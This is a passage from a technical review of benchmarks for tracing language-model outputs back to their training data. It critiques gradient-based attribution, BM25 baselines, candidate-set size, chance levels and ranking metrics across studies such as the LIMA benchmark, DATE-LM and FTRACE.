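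Wang and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on the Pile, a large public text collection from which the copyrighted material had gone. They then took a passage from the training data and used GPT-4 to make four queries from it:

- **Partial copy:** the passage itself, unchanged, as the answer to an invented writing prompt.
- **Paraphrase:** GPT-4's rewording of the passage.
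- **Significant paraphrase:** a second rewording, after a request to make it look less like the original.
- **Similar topic:** a new writing prompt and answer on a topic "less similar but not completely irrelevant".

One of the passages describes how the band OAG recruited new members. Its "similar topic" query is a short story about a classical violinist who tries playing jazz.

For each query, every method ranked about 320,000 training texts. The table shows the average rank of the original passage, where 1 is best.

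| Method | Partial copy | Paraphrase | Significant paraphrase | Similar topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 20,917.3 |
| Influence function | 1 | 1 | 39.3 | 292 |
| Data Shapley, first order | 1 | 1 | 32.3 | 145.6 |
| Data Shapley, second order | 1 | 1 | 32 | 141.6 |

These figures come from the 2024 preprint. In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wang and colleagues keep their main conclusion that training data contributes significantly even to a complete rewrite on the same topic.

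The averages rest on three passages, one each from Wikipedia, CNN and Princeton University's website. An average rank of 32 could mean ranks of 30, 32 and 34, or 1, 1 and 94. BM25's average of 20,917 could come almost entirely from one passage. The table suggests that the methods differ, but convincing evidence would require many more passages.

For ordinary paraphrases, every method had an average rank of 1, meaning it put all three originals first among 320,000 texts. BM25 did so without using the model. So a large candidate set doesn't by itself make ordinary paraphrases hard enough to distinguish a gradient method from a word search.

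BM25 did much better than the gradient methods on significant paraphrases because these kept rare words from the original texts. For example, GPT-4 rearranged the sentences about OAG but kept the names of all four new members, the name of their academy and the band's own word for its style, "aslinatif". Hardly any other text in the Pile is likely to contain these words. BM25 is therefore the better choice for tracing the passage to its source. It is less clear whether the gradient methods made a mistake, since the thirty or so texts that they ranked above the original on average may have done more to lower the query's loss.

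The gap between Data Shapley and the influence function is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues suggest that it arises because estimates of the leave-one-out effect are inherently noisy. But they computed the influence function only on GPT-2's last linear layers, which could also explain the gap.

The last column is the most striking. Wang and colleagues use it to argue that the owners of training data should get a share of the royalties for generated text even when it doesn't resemble their work, but the ranks can't support that conclusion.

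A violin story is not a paraphrase of an article about OAG, so there is no reason to count that article as the right answer. The Pile contains many other texts about music, and BM25 may be right to rank thousands of texts above the article. A high rank is also weak evidence of a large contribution. Most training texts in the paper's plot have values close to zero, so the text ranked 142nd might have contributed very little.

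The "similar topic" queries also keep some of the original passage's form. The CNN passage opens with "The morning after Obama's win" and then quotes headlines from two newspapers. GPT-4's text about the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage opens with "The morning after the Supreme Court's landmark decision" and does the same. Kim and colleagues found that the form of an answer strongly affects gradients, so the gradient methods may have matched the two passages by their shared form as well as their subject.

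### What a fair paraphrase has to keep

Two texts with the same meaning can have different effects in training. For example, a training step on a German translation of an English paragraph would mostly change how the model handles German. The retrieval test is therefore fair only if training on the query would change the model in roughly the same way as training on the source.

For a prompt with an answer, the reworded prompt must still ask for the same thing, and the reworded answer must still provide it. The two must also still match, which they may not if the paraphraser handles them separately. For example, if a prompt asks how "big" differs from "large" and the paraphraser changes these words to "huge" and "sizeable", the answer may still discuss the original pair. A request to correct a sentence no longer makes sense if the paraphraser corrects the sentence, and a rhyming poem may stop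 rhyming. The exact wording is part of the content in these cases, so the paraphraser should leave it unchanged, along with computer code, quotations and numbers.

The words that a faithful paraphrase must keep are often the ones that make its source easy to find. Names and technical terms are rare, so BM25 gives them a lot of weight, and replacing them would change the meaning. GPT-4 kept the names in the OAG passage even after being asked to reduce the resemblance. Advice, opinion and fiction can be reworded more freely than factual text. Grouping queries by how many rare words they share with their sources, and reporting accuracy for each group, would show whether a method still works when they share few.

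### Scores near the ceiling

With 988 queries, a difference of 0.001 in accuracy is about one query, so the full gradient at 0.993 and the average MLP up projection at 0.991 differ by about two queries. Even if every paraphrase were sound, the full gradient's seven failures would be compatible with a long-run failure rate between about 0.3% and 1.5%.

The gap between 0.993 and 0.998 is larger, at five queries, but still not decisive. In the most favourable case, the higher-scoring method's two failures are among the other method's seven, so the methods disagree on five queries and the higher-scoring one is right on all five. If each disagreement were a coin toss, one method or the other would still win all five once in 16 tries. Four of the seven failures also involve the instruction prompts, so the comparison depends heavily on a few queries that may not be valid.

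The thesis calls the full gradient's result a "performance ceiling" and examines how few resources a smaller representation needs to reach it. The benchmark suits this purpose fairly well. It shows that the key projections lose some of the full gradient's information, since they fail on about 83 queries on average, while the full gradient fails on seven. But it can't show which of the top-scoring representations would give the best explanations.

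The margin between the source's cosine and the best distractor's might separate the methods better. Two methods that both find 981 sources could differ a lot in this margin, which can be computed from the stored dot products. The margins would need rescaling before any comparison, because cosines from different components can vary over different ranges.

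## Queries whose answers the model wrote itself

GPT-4o-mini, not the model under study, wrote the answers in the paraphrased queries. For a second set of 988 queries, Hinterleitner and colleagues gave each reworded prompt to the model under study, AMD-OLMo-1B-SFT, and paired the prompt with that model's answer. The candidates are still five original LIMA examples, including the source.

This is closer to how people would use such explanations. A developer who wants to know why a chatbot gave a wrong answer has the user's prompt and the chatbot's reply, and no paraphrase of a training example. (Real use is harder in one respect, since few users happen to ask a reworded version of a training prompt.)

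The brain-cell question in Hinterleitner's thesis shows how much the query changes when the model writes the answer. The source answer, which cites a study for nearly every claim, is that brain cells do migrate, some of them over long distances. In the model's answer, brain cells can also move, but the movement is "typically limited to short distances". The model's answer has no citations and includes the cytoskeleton, which the source never mentions. The query and its source share a question and a topic, but they differ on how far brain cells move, which is the point the question raises.

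### Accuracy close to chance

The full gradient found the source for about 215 of the 988 queries, an accuracy of 0.218. Random guessing among five candidates would find about 198. The standard error of a guesser's accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{988}}\approx 0.013$$

so 0.218 is about 1.4 standard errors above chance. A method that guessed at random would do at least this well roughly 9% of the time. The result is compatible with a long-run accuracy anywhere between about 0.19 and 0.24, so the full gradient may hold a little information about the source or none.

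Some of its parts do hold some. The table gives the mean accuracy for each type of component. It also gives a figure from the thesis for how closely the component's similarity scores track those of the full gradient, where 1 would be perfect agreement. (The "query projection" is a part of the attention mechanism and has nothing to do with the benchmark's queries.)

| Component | Accuracy on model-generated queries | Agreement with the full gradient's scores |
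|---|---|---|
| MLP, gate projection | 0.256 | 0.536 |
| Attention, query projection | 0.255 | 0.298 |
| MLP, up projection | 0.247 | 0.545 |
| Attention, output projection | 0.245 | 0.639 |
| MLP, down projection | 0.235 | 0.629 |
| Embedding | 0.231 | 0.275 |
| Full gradient | 0.218 | 1 |
| Attention, key projection | 0.208 | 0.229 |
| Attention, value projection | 0.198 | 0.615 |

The gate projections' score of 0.256 is more than four standard errors above chance, and averaging over 16 layers can only reduce the noise, so the result is not luck. Single matrices score from about 0.18 to 0.33. If all 113 scored at chance, the best would probably reach only about 0.23. The value projections' score of 0.198 is only two queries below chance, though Hinterleitner and colleagues describe it as worse than chance.

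Accuracy is highest in the early layers, dips in the middle and recovers somewhat towards the output, mainly in the MLP and the query projections. The paper attributes this to the early and late layers staying close to the actual tokens, while the middle layers do more abstract processing. That is plausible, but the result slightly weakens the case that gradients capture meaning. If the middle layers represented what a text is about regardless of its wording, they should be the best at linking two differently worded answers to the same question. The dip suggests that the few successes depend more on shared words or form than on shared meaning.

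### How much does dilution explain?

Hinterleitner and colleagues conclude that weaker components dilute the signal in the full gradient. This is possible because the dot product of two full gradients is the sum of the components' dot products, so components with long gradients affect the ranking most, whether or not they carry information about the source.

The last column of the table partly supports this reading. The value projections retrieve at chance level, yet their scores track the full gradient's quite closely. The query projections are among the best at retrieval, but their scores track the full gradient's poorly. The attention output projections don't fit this pattern, because their scores track the full gradient's most closely and they still reach 0.245 on retrieval.

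The thesis calls the full gradient "a weak and potentially misleading baseline" for these queries. Researchers often judge a compressed gradient by how closely its similarities match those of the full gradient. On these queries the full gradient has an accuracy of 0.218, so a compressed gradient that matched its similarities perfectly would have the same accuracy.

However, dilution can explain only a small part of the fall from 0.993. Even the best selection of components, which Hinterleitner and colleagues chose for its accuracy on this task, reached only about 0.36. Most of the fall must come from some other effect of changing the answer, because both kinds of query use the same reworded prompts.

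### The new answer may have too little in common with the old one

The loss covers only the answer's tokens, so when the model writes a new answer, the query and the source share almost nothing that the loss measures directly.

The second step of the argument for the retrieval test then fails, because it assumes that the query would change the model in much the same way as the source. A training step on the brain-cell source would make the model more likely to write that some brain cells travel far, while a step on the model's own answer would make it more likely to write that they don't. There is no reason to expect the two gradients to point the same way, so a method that ranks the source third may be comparing them correctly.

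The form of the answer changes too. The source reads like a small literature review, while the model wrote three plain paragraphs and a one-line summary. Kim and colleagues found that gradient cosine follows answer format more than task, and they saw the same pattern in LESS, a published tool that selects fine-tuning data by comparing gradients with those of a target task. When the target was a multiple-choice test with letter answers, LESS selected examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool, although the pool contained nothing from the test. In the LIMA benchmark, a distractor written in plain paragraphs could similarly outrank the source because its format is closer to that of the model's answer.

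If this explanation is right, accuracy should be higher on queries where the model's answer resembles the original. Hinterleitner and colleagues published both sets of answers, so anyone could check this by sorting the queries by word overlap between the two answers.

### The model may find its own text too predictable

A model's answer consists largely of tokens that the model considered likely, and likely tokens have small gradients. Yu and colleagues put this precisely by comparing the usual loss for one token, −log *p*, with another loss called the negative log-odds:

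$$L_{\text{nlo}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad \nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{nlo}}$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the usual loss multiplies the gradient's length by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. A token with probability 0.99 keeps 1% of its weight, and one with probability 0.2 keeps 80%.

The cosine ignores overall length, so the problem lies in the tokens that still contribute after the predictable ones have dropped out. In the model's answer about brain cells, the largest contributions may come from places where it could equally well have written "however" or "but", and those are weak evidence of where the answer came from.

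There is also a more basic problem. Suppose that the model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. The average gradient at a given position, over all the tokens *x* that it might have picked, is then

$$\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\nabla\big(-\log p_\theta(x)\big)=-\nabla\sum_x p_\theta(x)=-\nabla 1=0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. So the gradient of one sampled answer reflects how that answer differs from the others that the model might have given to the same prompt. Anything that nearly all of those answers have in common, such as being about brain cells, contributes almost nothing. To rank first, the source would have to favour this particular answer over the model's likely alternatives, and merely favouring talk of brain cells would not be enough. A paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini is different, because the model under study did not choose its words. (If the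 model always takes the most probable token instead of sampling, the average is no longer zero, but the factor 1 − *p* still shrinks the predictable tokens.)

Yu and colleagues found that switching to the negative log-odds can help a great deal. In one example, it moved a document that stated the fact in question from 582nd place out of 1,000 to first. In one of their harder settings, where 50 documents stated each fact, the plain gradient dot product ranked only 1% of those documents in its top 50. Using the negative log-odds raised this to 35%, and also scoring each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100%.

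This evidence only partly applies here. Each of their queries had a one-token answer, so the new loss multiplied the query's whole gradient by a single number, which can't change a ranking. The whole gain therefore came from reweighting tokens in the candidates. In the LIMA benchmark, the candidates are unlikely to be the main problem, since the full gradient handles them well when the query is a paraphrase. The gain would have to come from the long, model-written query, and nobody has shown that it would. Rerunning the benchmark with the negative log-odds would test this. A first check that takes less compute would be to see whether the sources of the most predictable answers are the hardest to find.

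### The assumed source may not be the real one

Both explanations so far assume that the source is the right example to retrieve. This is true in at least one sense for a paraphrased query, because GPT-4o-mini made the query from the source. For a model-generated query, only the prompt came from the source, and the model that wrote the answer had also trained on a great deal of other data.

AMD (2024) describes three stages of training before the version that Hinterleitner and colleagues used:

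| Stage | Approximate size in tokens |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on general text | 1.3 trillion |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu 2, which includes LIMA | 0.66 billion |
| Fine-tuning on three other collections | 7 billion |

The 988 LIMA examples contain about 630,000 tokens, or roughly one in 12,000 of the fine-tuning tokens. The model was trained on them before the 7 billion tokens of the last stage. A single example could still have affected the model, but it would be surprising if the brain-cell source were the main reason for an answer that contradicts it. The model more likely learned what it said about neurons and the cytoskeleton in pretraining, and its answering style from thousands of fine-tuning examples.

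If so, the benchmark's label is wrong and the method may be fine. Even a perfect measure of influence would fail, because the five candidates might all have had a negligible effect on the answer, making their order close to arbitrary. Conversely, a method that only looked for the candidate with the most similar question could pass even if that candidate had no effect on the answer.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* argues that open-ended generation has no tractable ground truth for attribution, because a text may combine facts, style and structure that don't trace back to any one example. Its evaluation therefore trains the model for one step on the examples that a method ranks highest and measures how much the probability of the generated text changes, which requires no labelled source.

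Retraining experiments also suggest that fine-tuning examples can matter less than they seem to. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, the experimenters fine-tuned OLMo 3, a newer 7-billion-parameter model, on 25,000 examples. They looked for the examples behind habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the tenth of the data that an attribution method ranked highest generally reduced these habits no more than removing a random tenth did. Refusals of harmful requests were the main exception. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", so a filter could in principle have removed all of them. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced many of the habits. The experimenters suspect that the model already had most of them and that fine-tuning only brought them out.

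They also ran a control in which they planted 6,000 examples of risky financial advice that made the model misbehave more broadly. A language model that read and rated each example found 97% of them, and removing the examples it picked eliminated the misbehaviour, so filtering can work when particular examples are responsible. The gradient-based method, EK-FAC, did only slightly better than random removal even here, which makes its failures elsewhere harder to interpret. These experiments concern broad habits, and a specific factual claim may depend more on specific examples. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a fine-tuning example shaped an answer just because it contains the same question.

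Other benchmarks ensure the label is correct by controlling the training data, for instance by using invented facts. *TrueMuse* (2026) similarly fine-tunes a music model on selected clips, so that every piece the model then generates has a known set of fine-tuning sources.

### A crossed design

The following experiment is a suggestion, not something that Hinterleitner and colleagues ran. It varies the prompt and the answer separately, while keeping the candidates and the score the same:

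| | Source's original answer | Answer written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | the source itself, which should always rank first | not yet tested |
| Reworded prompt | not yet tested | 0.218 |

Both rows should use the same model-written answer, so that only the prompt differs between them. The reworded prompt with the original answer should score close to 1, since paraphrasing both parts gave 0.993. The original prompt with the model's answer is the more informative combination. If its accuracy stays near 0.218, the new answer is enough to make the method fail even when the prompt matches the source word for word. If it rises sharply, the reworded prompt causes part of the drop in accuracy, and this effect didn't show up in the paraphrased queries because their answers were so easy to match.

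These four combinations can't show why accuracy is low with the new answer. Testing that requires a third column, with an answer that GPT-4o-mini writes to the same prompt without seeing the original. This answer would also differ from the source in content, but it would be less predictable to the model under study. If accuracy stays low, the difference in content is probably the cause. If accuracy rises well above 0.218, predictability is the better explanation, provided that GPT-4o-mini's answers are no closer to the originals than the model's own. Word overlap would give a rough check of that closeness.

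One more fine-tuning run might show whether the label is wrong. Comparing finished texts cannot, because that depends on what happened in training. AMD released the model from before fine-tuning, so one could repeat both fine-tuning stages with a random half of the LIMA examples left out, then compute the new model's loss on all 988 model-written answers. If the sources shaped those answers, the loss should rise more for answers whose sources were left out than for the rest. If it rose equally in both groups, the sources had no detectable effect of their own, and gradient cosine should not be faulted for failing to retrieve them.

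## Candidate sets, chance levels and scores

The accuracies of 0.993 and 0.218 both describe a choice among five candidates. Each query's candidate set leaves out 983 other LIMA examples and several billion tokens of other fine-tuning data, so the score depends heavily on which four distractors are included.

### How BM25 picks the five

Hinterleitner and colleagues score all 988 LIMA examples against the query with BM25 and keep the top five. If the source is not among them, it replaces the example in fifth place.

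Comparing every query with every example would take 988 × 988 = 976,144 gradient comparisons. Comparing each query with only five candidates takes 988 × 5 = 4,940, about half a percent as many. This reduction matters because the program has to recompute the full gradients for each query.

Hinterleitner's thesis justifies the shortcut with preliminary runs on smaller subsets, where the source "consistently produced one of the highest similarity scores". But the benchmark counts only the highest score as a success. The thesis shows one all-against-all comparison, of only 625 pairs, for the 25 paraphrases mentioned earlier. No one tested whether gradient cosine can find a source in the whole of LIMA, let alone in the whole training set.

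Because the source is inserted into the candidate set, the benchmark measures only the second stage of a search and can't detect cases where the first stage would miss the source. Someone explaining a real output doesn't know the source and so can't insert it. If BM25 kept the source in its top five for 90% of queries, for example, then BM25 followed by gradient cosine could succeed on at most 90%.

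It also matters which text BM25 compares. The thesis defines the score over whole examples, prompt and answer together. On that definition, a model-generated query gets distractors that share words with the model's new answer, and these may differ from the distractors for the paraphrased query with the same source. Part of the fall from 0.993 to 0.218 could then come from harder distractors. (A footnote in the paper mentions only the length of the prompts. If BM25 compared prompts alone, both queries would get the same five candidates, because they share a prompt.)

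### From five candidates to 988

A rough calculation shows how much the small set could hide. Suppose that every distractor has the same probability *p* of beating the source, independently of the others. The source comes first only if it beats all four, so

$$(1-p)^4=0.993\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.0018$$

Each distractor wins about 0.18% of the time. If all 987 other LIMA examples were equally hard to beat, the accuracy would be

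$$(1-p)^{987}=0.993^{987/4}\approx 0.18$$

(The 0.18% and the 0.18 look alike by accident.) The same calculation for the best selection of components, which scored 0.998 with five candidates, gives a very different result:

| Number of candidates | Implied accuracy, full gradient | Implied accuracy, best selection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 988 | 0.18 | 0.61 |

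A difference of five queries would grow to more than 400. These figures show how a small candidate set can give quite different methods similar scores near 1, but they are not predictions, since they rest on seven failures in one column and two in the other.

The figure of 0.18 is almost certainly too low. BM25 picks the distractors that share the most words with the query, and most of the other 983 examples have little to do with it. The formula also wrongly assumes that the comparisons are independent. A random guesser has an accuracy of 0.2 with five candidates and 1/988, or about 0.001, with all of them, but the formula would predict 0.2 to the power of 247, which is less than one in 10<sup>172</sup>. The comparisons are not independent because they all involve the same source, and a source that happens to get a high score outscores nearly all the distractors at once.

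The failures also cluster, with four of the seven coming from the instruction prompts. Extra distractors would often outrank the source on the same few queries that already count as failures. Wang and colleagues provide some direct evidence too. The gradient methods they tested found all three originals of their ordinary paraphrases among about 320,000 texts.

However, a distractor that is hard for BM25 may not be hard for gradient cosine. If gradients follow the form of an answer as closely as Kim and colleagues found, the distractor most likely to outrank the correct example could be one with the same layout but few of the same words, which BM25 would leave out. The only firm conclusion is that 0.993 is an upper limit for a search over all of LIMA, because adding distractors can never turn a failure into a success.

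Only a full ranking would give the actual figure, and running one is feasible. At the speed of the five-candidate run, ranking all 988 examples for every paraphrased query would take roughly 600 hours on one H100 chip. The thesis reports 927 hours for its tests of random projection, a way of compressing gradients, on the same queries. A check using a single attention output projection would need much less computation. Its gradient takes up about 17 MB per example, so the gradients for all the sources and paraphrased queries could be computed once and stored in about 33 GB. Attention output projections have an average accuracy of 0.992 with five candidates, so a sharp fall with 988 would suggest that the full gradient might also do worse.

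### Random, word-matched and meaning-matched distractors

Random distractors are usually the easiest to beat. A random LIMA example seldom has anything to do with brain cells, so even a weak method will tend to rank the source above it. But random distractors allow a fair estimate of the source's rank in a full search. If a share *f* of them rank above the source, its expected rank among all 988 examples is 1 + 987*f*. For example, if 1% rank above it, its expected rank is about 11th. Using fifty random distractors per query would estimate the average rank while scoring about a twentieth as many examples as a full search. The four examples at the top of a BM25 list can't be used for this estimate, because they are not typical of the rest.

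Word-matched distractors make the test harder, but not equally for every method. BM25 would have the same accuracy with these five candidates as with all 988, because the distractor it scores highest is always among the five. The distractor that gradient cosine scores highest may be outside the set, so comparing the two methods on these candidates could favor gradient cosine.

Meaning-matched distractors come from an embedding search. For the brain-cell question, the search might find an example about how neurons reach their places in an embryo, even if it didn't contain the words "brain" or "move". These distractors prevent a method from succeeding on topic alone, but the closer they are in meaning, the more likely one of them is also a correct answer. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026), which is about searching the scientific literature for ideas that could solve a given problem, addresses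 this by rating each paper's usefulness from 0 to 3. A paper that looks relevant counts as a wrong answer only if it scores 0 or 1. An attribution benchmark could similarly check whether a distractor would teach the model much the same thing as the source.

Filtering by meaning doesn't always distort the result. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) trains a small model to reproduce the rankings of a slower attribution method. Drawing the small model's training images from each query's nearest neighbours caused no significant drop in performance. Adding a few unrelated images helped, but adding too many hindered learning. Performance was measured by agreement with the slower method, so the result doesn't show that the filter kept the images with the most actual influence.

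Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured in *DATE-LM* how much lookalike distractors can change a score. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples in a fine-tuning set of about 10,000 harmless conversations and asked each method to rank the unsafe ones highest. In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe replies to toxic prompts, such as refusals, which look much like the unsafe examples. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and below 0.01 for a random one. The attribution scores in the table are for Llama-3.1-8B. WildGuard is a language model trained to detect unsafe text.

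| Method | Ordinary distractors | With lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal states | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Comparing internal states looks nearly perfect and clearly better than the classifier when the distractors are ordinary, but it is much worse than the classifier when they are lookalikes. The ranking of LESS and gradient cosine also reverses, so using a benchmark with only one type of distractor could easily lead to choosing the wrong method.

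Li and colleagues train their own ranking model with a mix of unrelated documents, close neighbours from an embedding search, and anti-documents. A benchmark could use a similar mix of distractors, as long as it reports a separate score for each type. A single average would not show that a method ranks the correct training example above every random distractor but below most of the close ones.

### How ranking measures disagree

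Retrieval accuracy, also called top-1 accuracy or Hit@1, depends only on the top-ranked candidate. Other measures use more of the ranking, and a method that scores higher on one measure can score lower on another. Suppose that three of ten candidate training documents state the fact in a query. Method A ranks these three documents 1st, 8th and 9th, and method B ranks them 2nd, 3rd and 4th.

| Measure | How to compute it for one query | A | B |
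|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 1 if a correct document is first, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the rank of the first correct document | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean rank | average rank of the correct documents (lower is better) | 6 | 3 |
| Recall@3, any hit | 1 if the top three include a correct document | 1 | 1 |
| Recall@3, share found | share of the correct documents in the top three | 0.33 | 0.67 |
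| Recall@5, share found | share of the correct documents in the top five | 0.33 | 1 |
| Average precision | at each correct document, the share of documents so far that are correct, then the average of these shares | 0.53 | 0.64 |

A benchmark averages these values over its queries. The average reciprocal rank is called the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Method A does better on top-1 accuracy and MRR, method B does better on four of the other measures, and they tie on the any-hit version of Recall@3.

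Benchmarks use the name "Recall@k" for different measures. Li and colleagues use the any-hit version with *k* = 10. Yu and colleagues use the share found and set *k* to the number of correct documents, so their score for the example above would be the 0.33 or 0.67 in the fifth row. The two versions give the same score when each query has only one correct answer, and if *k* is also 1, that score is retrieval accuracy.

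These metrics also rank methods differently in practice. In a task where Jiao and colleagues traced facts to supporting examples, LESS had the best MRR on Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.991, but found only 49% of the supporting examples in its top 50. Gradient cosine had an MRR of 0.970 and found 63%. LESS is the better choice for someone who wants one good example, and gradient cosine for someone who wants to remove everything that supports the fact. An auditor who can read ten documents and needs only one to be right would care most about the any-hit version of Recall@10. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which traces an AI agent's behaviour to earlier steps in the same task, reports Hit@1 and MRR for the main cause, and Recall@K and mean average precision for the whole chain of causes.

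Mean rank is also more sensitive than MRR to a single severe failure. Suppose a method ranks 987 of 988 sources first for their queries and the remaining one last. That failure doubles the mean rank from 1 to 2, while the MRR falls only from 1 to 0.999. Mean rank is therefore useful for detecting rare, severe failures, but a few of them can outweigh the results of all other queries.

None of these scores means much without its chance level, which depends on the number of candidates. With one correct answer per query, a random ranking gives on average:

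| Measure | 5 candidates | 988 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Mean rank | 3 | 494.5 |
| MRR | 0.457 | 0.008 |
| Recall@5 | 1 | 0.005 |

With five candidates, ranking at random gives an expected MRR of 0.457, and every method gets a Recall@5 of 1. The accuracy of 0.218 on model-generated queries is close to the chance level of 0.2 for five candidates, but it would be impressive in a search over all 988 examples.

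Chance also explains why the plain gradient dot product found only 1% of the correct documents in the hard setting of the benchmark by Yu and colleagues. That setting had 5,000 documents, made up of 50 documents for each of 50 facts and 2,500 distractors. A random ranking would on average place 50/5,000, or 1%, of a fact's documents in the top 50.

### Three roles for a rewritten text

In the *Select or Project?* benchmark, only the query is a rewrite. The paper's introduction makes it sound as if the distractors were rewrites too, because it describes the task as finding the original "among alternative prompt–completion pairs generated using various strategies". Other benchmarks do include rewrites among the candidates, either as further correct answers or as distractors, and this changes what a success means.

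Li and colleagues count both an article and its paraphrases as correct answers. This is fair in their setting because they also train the model on the paraphrases, which contain the same facts. Counting paraphrases avoids penalising a method for ranking one above its original, but a success doesn't show which version the model learned from. Accepting more answers also raises the chance level. With three acceptable documents instead of one in a large collection, a random ranking is almost three times as likely to have a hit in its top ten.

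In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use paraphrases as distractors to test whether a model was trained on a particular book. The test involves no attribution method. Claude 2.0 writes three paraphrases of a passage, and the model under test must pick the verbatim passage from the four versions in a multiple-choice question. Because models tend to favour certain positions, the researchers ask each question in all 24 possible orders, which gives 720 answers for a book with 30 passages. They compare the share of correct answers with the share for books published in 2023 or later, which the models could not have trained on. On the older, suspect books, ChatGPT picked the verbatim passage 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 73%, where guessing would give 25%.

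In *DE-COP*, a model has to notice differences in wording to pick the verbatim passage, whereas the LIMA benchmark requires a method to match a paraphrased query to its source despite such differences. A procedure that responded only to meaning could therefore do very well on LIMA but would have to guess in *DE-COP*.

When the distractors are paraphrases, the rewriter's style can also give the answer away. Duarte and colleagues tested for this by having ChatGPT write the paraphrases instead of Claude 2.0. They measured how well the test separates suspect books from recent ones by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen suspect book gets a higher share of correct answers than a randomly chosen recent one. For Claude 2.1, the AUC fell from 0.948 to 0.884 with ChatGPT's paraphrases. They suggest that a model is slightly better at recognising text it generated itself, which would let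 Claude rule out some wrong options by their style.

This is early evidence of a leak, from one model and two rewriters. Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT's paraphrases were closer to the originals and therefore harder to tell apart from them. Recognising its own style should also help Claude on recent books, so it isn't obvious why it would widen the gap between the two groups. Testing ChatGPT on both sets of paraphrases would help decide between these explanations. If each model did better with paraphrases from its own family, style would be the more likely cause.

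Ten human readers who took the same test averaged 34%, not far above chance. They did better on the recent books than on the older, suspect ones, so the paraphrases of the older books were probably not easier to spot in general. But people can miss patterns of style that a language model detects, so a human check can't rule out a leak.

The LIMA benchmark avoids this leak because GPT-4o-mini wrote none of the five candidates. Adding GPT-4o-mini rewrites as distractors could draw a method away from the source, since they would share a style with the paraphrased query. If the rewrites were instead added as further correct answers among human-written distractors, a method could succeed by matching style alone. Having GPT-4o-mini reword every candidate would remove both biases, but the test would then no longer rank the texts that the explained model was trained on.

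## Word overlap and distractors that lack the fact

BM25 can find a source through shared words alone. If it does as well as a gradient method on a benchmark, the gradient method's success there is weak evidence that it has traced anything the model learned. Several groups have therefore tried to build tests that can't be solved by word matching alone.

### Tracing facts to the sentences that state them

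Word matching was already strong on FTRACE, the first benchmark for tracing facts. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) wanted to identify the training examples that taught a language model a given fact. They call these examples the fact's proponents.

The experimenters needed facts with a known origin, so they looked for ones that a pretrained model didn't know and fine-tuned the model on sentences stating them. The sentences come from summaries in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Each training example hides the subject or object of a fact, and the model learns to fill the gap. The queries express the same facts in template sentences that also have a gap. The dataset has about 1.56 million training examples and 31,479 queries. The average query has 83 proponents (training examples that state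 its fact), because several sentences can express the same fact and each sentence appears more than once, with different words hidden.

Scoring every example with gradients took too much computation, so each method ranked a smaller candidate set that was certain to include the proponents. BM25 had higher precision than both the gradient methods and the methods that compare internal states. Akyürek and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first, which they call saturation, is that the model may have nearly learned some of the facts before fine-tuning, in which case the new sentences changed it little and left little for an attribution method to detect. The second is that the queries and their proponents share many words, which helps BM25.

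The labels are also questionable, because FTRACE mostly counts only literal statements of a fact. A model could work out that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that gives his birthplace as Honolulu. *TRAK* (2023), which tests a gradient method of the same name on FTRACE, describes the task as finding the examples that "cause" a model to produce a fact, but the score measures how well a method finds texts that express it. BM25 could therefore score highest and still be poor at finding causes.

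Jiao and colleagues reran FTRACE in 2025 on newer models. They used 285 queries with ten supporting examples each and added 5,000 unrelated examples, for a total of 6,708 after accounting for overlaps. They also built their own factual task to remove BM25's advantage. The table gives Recall@50 on both tasks, which is the share of supporting examples that a method ranks in its top 50. Pythia-1B is a public research model with a billion parameters.

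| Method | FTRACE, Pythia-1B | FTRACE, Llama-3.1-8B | New task, Pythia-1B | New task, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.780 | 0.866 | 0.305 | 0.313 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.226 | 0.257 | 0.493 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.174 | 0.036 | 0.500 | 0.491 |
| Similarity of internal states | 0.120 | 0.370 | 0.376 | 0.625 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.113 | 0.013 | 0.466 | 0.226 |

On FTRACE with Pythia-1B, BM25 found 78% of the supporting examples, while the best gradient method found 22.6%. A random ranking would find less than 1%, so gradient cosine does better than chance. But BM25 is much better for finding the sentences behind a fact, and the larger model didn't narrow the gap.

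### Teaching the model false answers

Jiao and colleagues' own task uses false facts. They chose 20 entities, such as countries and companies, and took the training examples whose answer was one of them. For each entity, they replaced the answer in half of the examples with the same wrong entity. One altered example pairs "Caciocavallo was created in the country of" with "Canada", although the cheese is Italian. After fine-tuning, the model also completes "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada". That completion becomes a query, and the correct retrievals are the training examples in which Canada replaced Italy.

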